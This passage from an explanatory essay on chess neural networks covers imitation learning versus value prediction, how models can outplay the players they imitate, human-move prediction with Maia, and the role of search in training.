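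But an imperfect predictor that finds the best move more often is not necessarily the stronger player. In the comparison above, the position-value predictor agreed with Stockfish only 1.8 percentage points more often than the move predictor did, yet it was 257 Elo points stronger. Much of the difference in strength presumably comes from how bad their other moves were. Suppose one player finds the best move 95 per cent of the time and otherwise plays a move that lowers its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, while another finds the best move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise lowers its chance by 2. The first loses an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 percentage points per move, and the second loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

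Miłosz and colleagues produced a more extreme case by training Monroe and colleagues' move predictor further on puzzles alone. The retrained network solved 96.8 per cent of their puzzles, up from 93.9 per cent, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169 and lost 730. Unlike puzzles, many positions in a game have no winning move, so a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at other positions.

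A player with accurate values can also fail to finish a won game. When Stockfish saw a forced checkmate, Ruoss and colleagues recorded the value as 100 per cent, however many moves it would take, so their network gave the same value to a mate in three and a mate in five. It could choose one plan, switch to another on the next move, and never carry out either. Each choice satisfied the modest claim, because no other move had a higher value, even though the game got no closer to checkmate.

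A perfect player could safely delay a win in this way, since it would always see when another delay would throw the win away. Delay is dangerous for a player who makes mistakes. If each move carries a 1 per cent risk of spoiling the win, a player who needs three moves will succeed 97 per cent of the time, and one who takes 50 moves only about 61 per cent of the time. Ruoss and colleagues therefore used Stockfish in some winning positions. If the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. So the program that played on Lichess sometimes used search to finish games that the network was already winning.

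### Playing better than the players one imitates

A network trained only to imitate chess players can play better than they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained on records of Lichess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. The networks learned only to predict the next character in the record of a game. Their training data didn't include the rules, board positions or evaluations of moves. Based on 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both had ratings of around 1500.

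This happened only when the networks nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, which works like a majority vote among the players. If a network instead makes each move as often as the players did, its average result in any position is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

A network that always plays the most common move among players avoids mistakes that differ from player to player, but it always repeats the mistakes that most players share. Suppose that in nine positions out of ten, each player finds the best move 60 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are scattered over many other moves. In the tenth position, 70 per cent of players make the same mistake and 30 per cent find the best move. On average, a player finds the best move 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57 per cent of the time. The network finds it 90 per cent of the time, because it plays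 the best move in the first nine positions and the shared mistake in the tenth.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing a move in the same positions. Playing the most probable move raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, with large gains in a few positions and little change in most. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake.

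Their third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't outplay those players. They suggest this was because its data were less varied. In positions that came up more than 100 times, these players' choices differed less than those of the weaker groups. If stronger players are more likely to agree on a wrong move, a vote will correct fewer of their mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the variety of moves while keeping the players' strength the same.

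In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements by 100 simulated experts about fictional people and places. Simulating the experts let them control how errors were distributed. Each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, but the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Because the experts' errors were independent, the correct answer could be the most common one even if only a fifth of them gave it. When experts share misconceptions, a model can still outperform them if they write mainly about what they know, because the training data then contains more statements from experts who know a subject than from those who don't.

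The forum objection is therefore not necessarily true, though it often holds in practice. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network can outperform even a single player it learns from, if that player's mistakes are random. Someone who perfectly predicted a master's most likely move, and played it, would avoid the master's occasional slips. But a network adds errors of its own, and a very strong player makes few random mistakes for it to remove. The networks that learned from Stockfish played worse than Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert could.

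### Predicting what a person will play

To predict how Omar will reply, Nora needs a program that makes the same mistakes he does. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether strong engines could predict the moves of ordinary players on Lichess. Versions of Stockfish predicted between 33 and 41 per cent of the moves, and the best version of Leela predicted 46 per cent.

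Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games by players in a narrow range of ratings. The networks predicted players' moves with 46 to 53 per cent accuracy, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting how far they looked ahead didn't show this pattern. The strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a weak person.

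Two other results show how predicting a person's move differs from choosing the best one. When Maia searched before predicting a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search makes programs play better. When it also received the last few moves of the game, its accuracy rose by about 3 points. Earlier moves help predict a person's next move because they are evidence of what the person is planning, but they don't affect which move is best, except through a few rules such as those on castling and repeated positions.

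The 2020 figures are now out of date. On a later test of 884,049 positions, Monroe and colleagues report accuracies of 51.6 per cent for the original Maia, 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 57.1 per cent for their own Maia-3. The best earlier program, Allie, reached 55.9 per cent with search and 55.7 per cent without it. Programs can also adapt to an individual. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a method that needs only about 20 of a player's games to predict that player's moves about 2 percentage points more accurately.

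Finding good moves is much more useful for predicting what people will do when they are among the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined a smaller version of Maia-3 with Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked as most likely. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The improvement was greatest when Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Carlson excluded known computer accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, because including them would have greatly exaggerated how well an engine predicts people. There was almost no gain for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but Carlson had supplied Stockfish's evaluations for only a small share of their positions, so this result doesn't show that the evaluations are useless for predicting those players' moves.

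One network can contain the information needed both to predict a blunder and to find the best move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when given a low player rating and the best move when given a high one. Probes of the network's internal activity identified 172 features of a position, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96 per cent accuracy at every rating, so missing information about threats doesn't explain the predicted blunders.

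Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this activity into a move. At ratings below 1200, the network had chosen the best move in 14.4 per cent of these positions. After retraining, it chose the best move in 82.8 per cent of similar positions it hadn't trained on. The result shows that much the same information can support a correct forecast of a blunder or a choice of the best move, depending on what the last layer has learned to produce. It doesn't show that Maia-2 works out the best move and then rejects it, because the retraining taught the network to give the strong player's answer.

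### The search behind the predictions

Ruoss and colleagues' tournament also included Leela and AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program on which Leela's method is based. Each played by predicting moves, by predicting values, and with a search guided by both predictions:

| Program | Elo from predicted moves | Elo from predicted values | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
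| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In both programs, search added more than 400 points to the better of the two predictions. Even in the middle column, the program searches a little, because it estimates the result of every legal move before choosing one. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* classes such programs as searching one move deep, but unlike minimax, they don't examine the opponent's replies.

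Search also played a large part in training all these networks. Ruoss and colleagues' networks learned values that Stockfish had produced by searching. Leela's value predictor learned from the results of games in which search chose the moves. A network that plays without search therefore reuses the results of earlier searches, mostly in positions that were not in its training data.

Reusing them this way has a drawback. A search may favour a move because the program will be able to search again on its next turn and find the right follow-up. A network that can't search may miss the follow-up, so for that network another move may be better. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by letting Monroe and colleagues' network play against itself without search. After each move, they compared its new estimate of the result with its estimate before the move:

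A = (1 − v′) − v

Here v is the player's expected score before the move, and v′ is the opponent's expected score after it, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the player's expected score was 0.60 and the opponent's is now 0.35, the player's is now 0.65, so A is 0.05 and training makes that move more likely in future. A measures improvement over the player's earlier expectation, which is one of the baselines in the patient's case. The network uses this comparison only during training, and in a game it plays the move to which it gives the highest probability.

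The gains were small. The highest-rated version was 16.6 points stronger than the original, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Miłosz and colleagues point out that they chose it from many versions, so the optimizer's curse probably accounts for part of the gain. The network also started as an imitation of a search, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have become this strong without a search.

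Another objection on the forum raised the real difficulty that a best-move predictor needs training data on optimal moves, which may not exist. Ruoss and colleagues' network can choose good moves without much search during a game because Stockfish had already run billions of searches to label the network's training data. More accurate predictions of human games wouldn't replace those searches. A perfect version of Maia would give the right probability to every human blunder, but a player who wanted to win would still need to know which moves were blunders.
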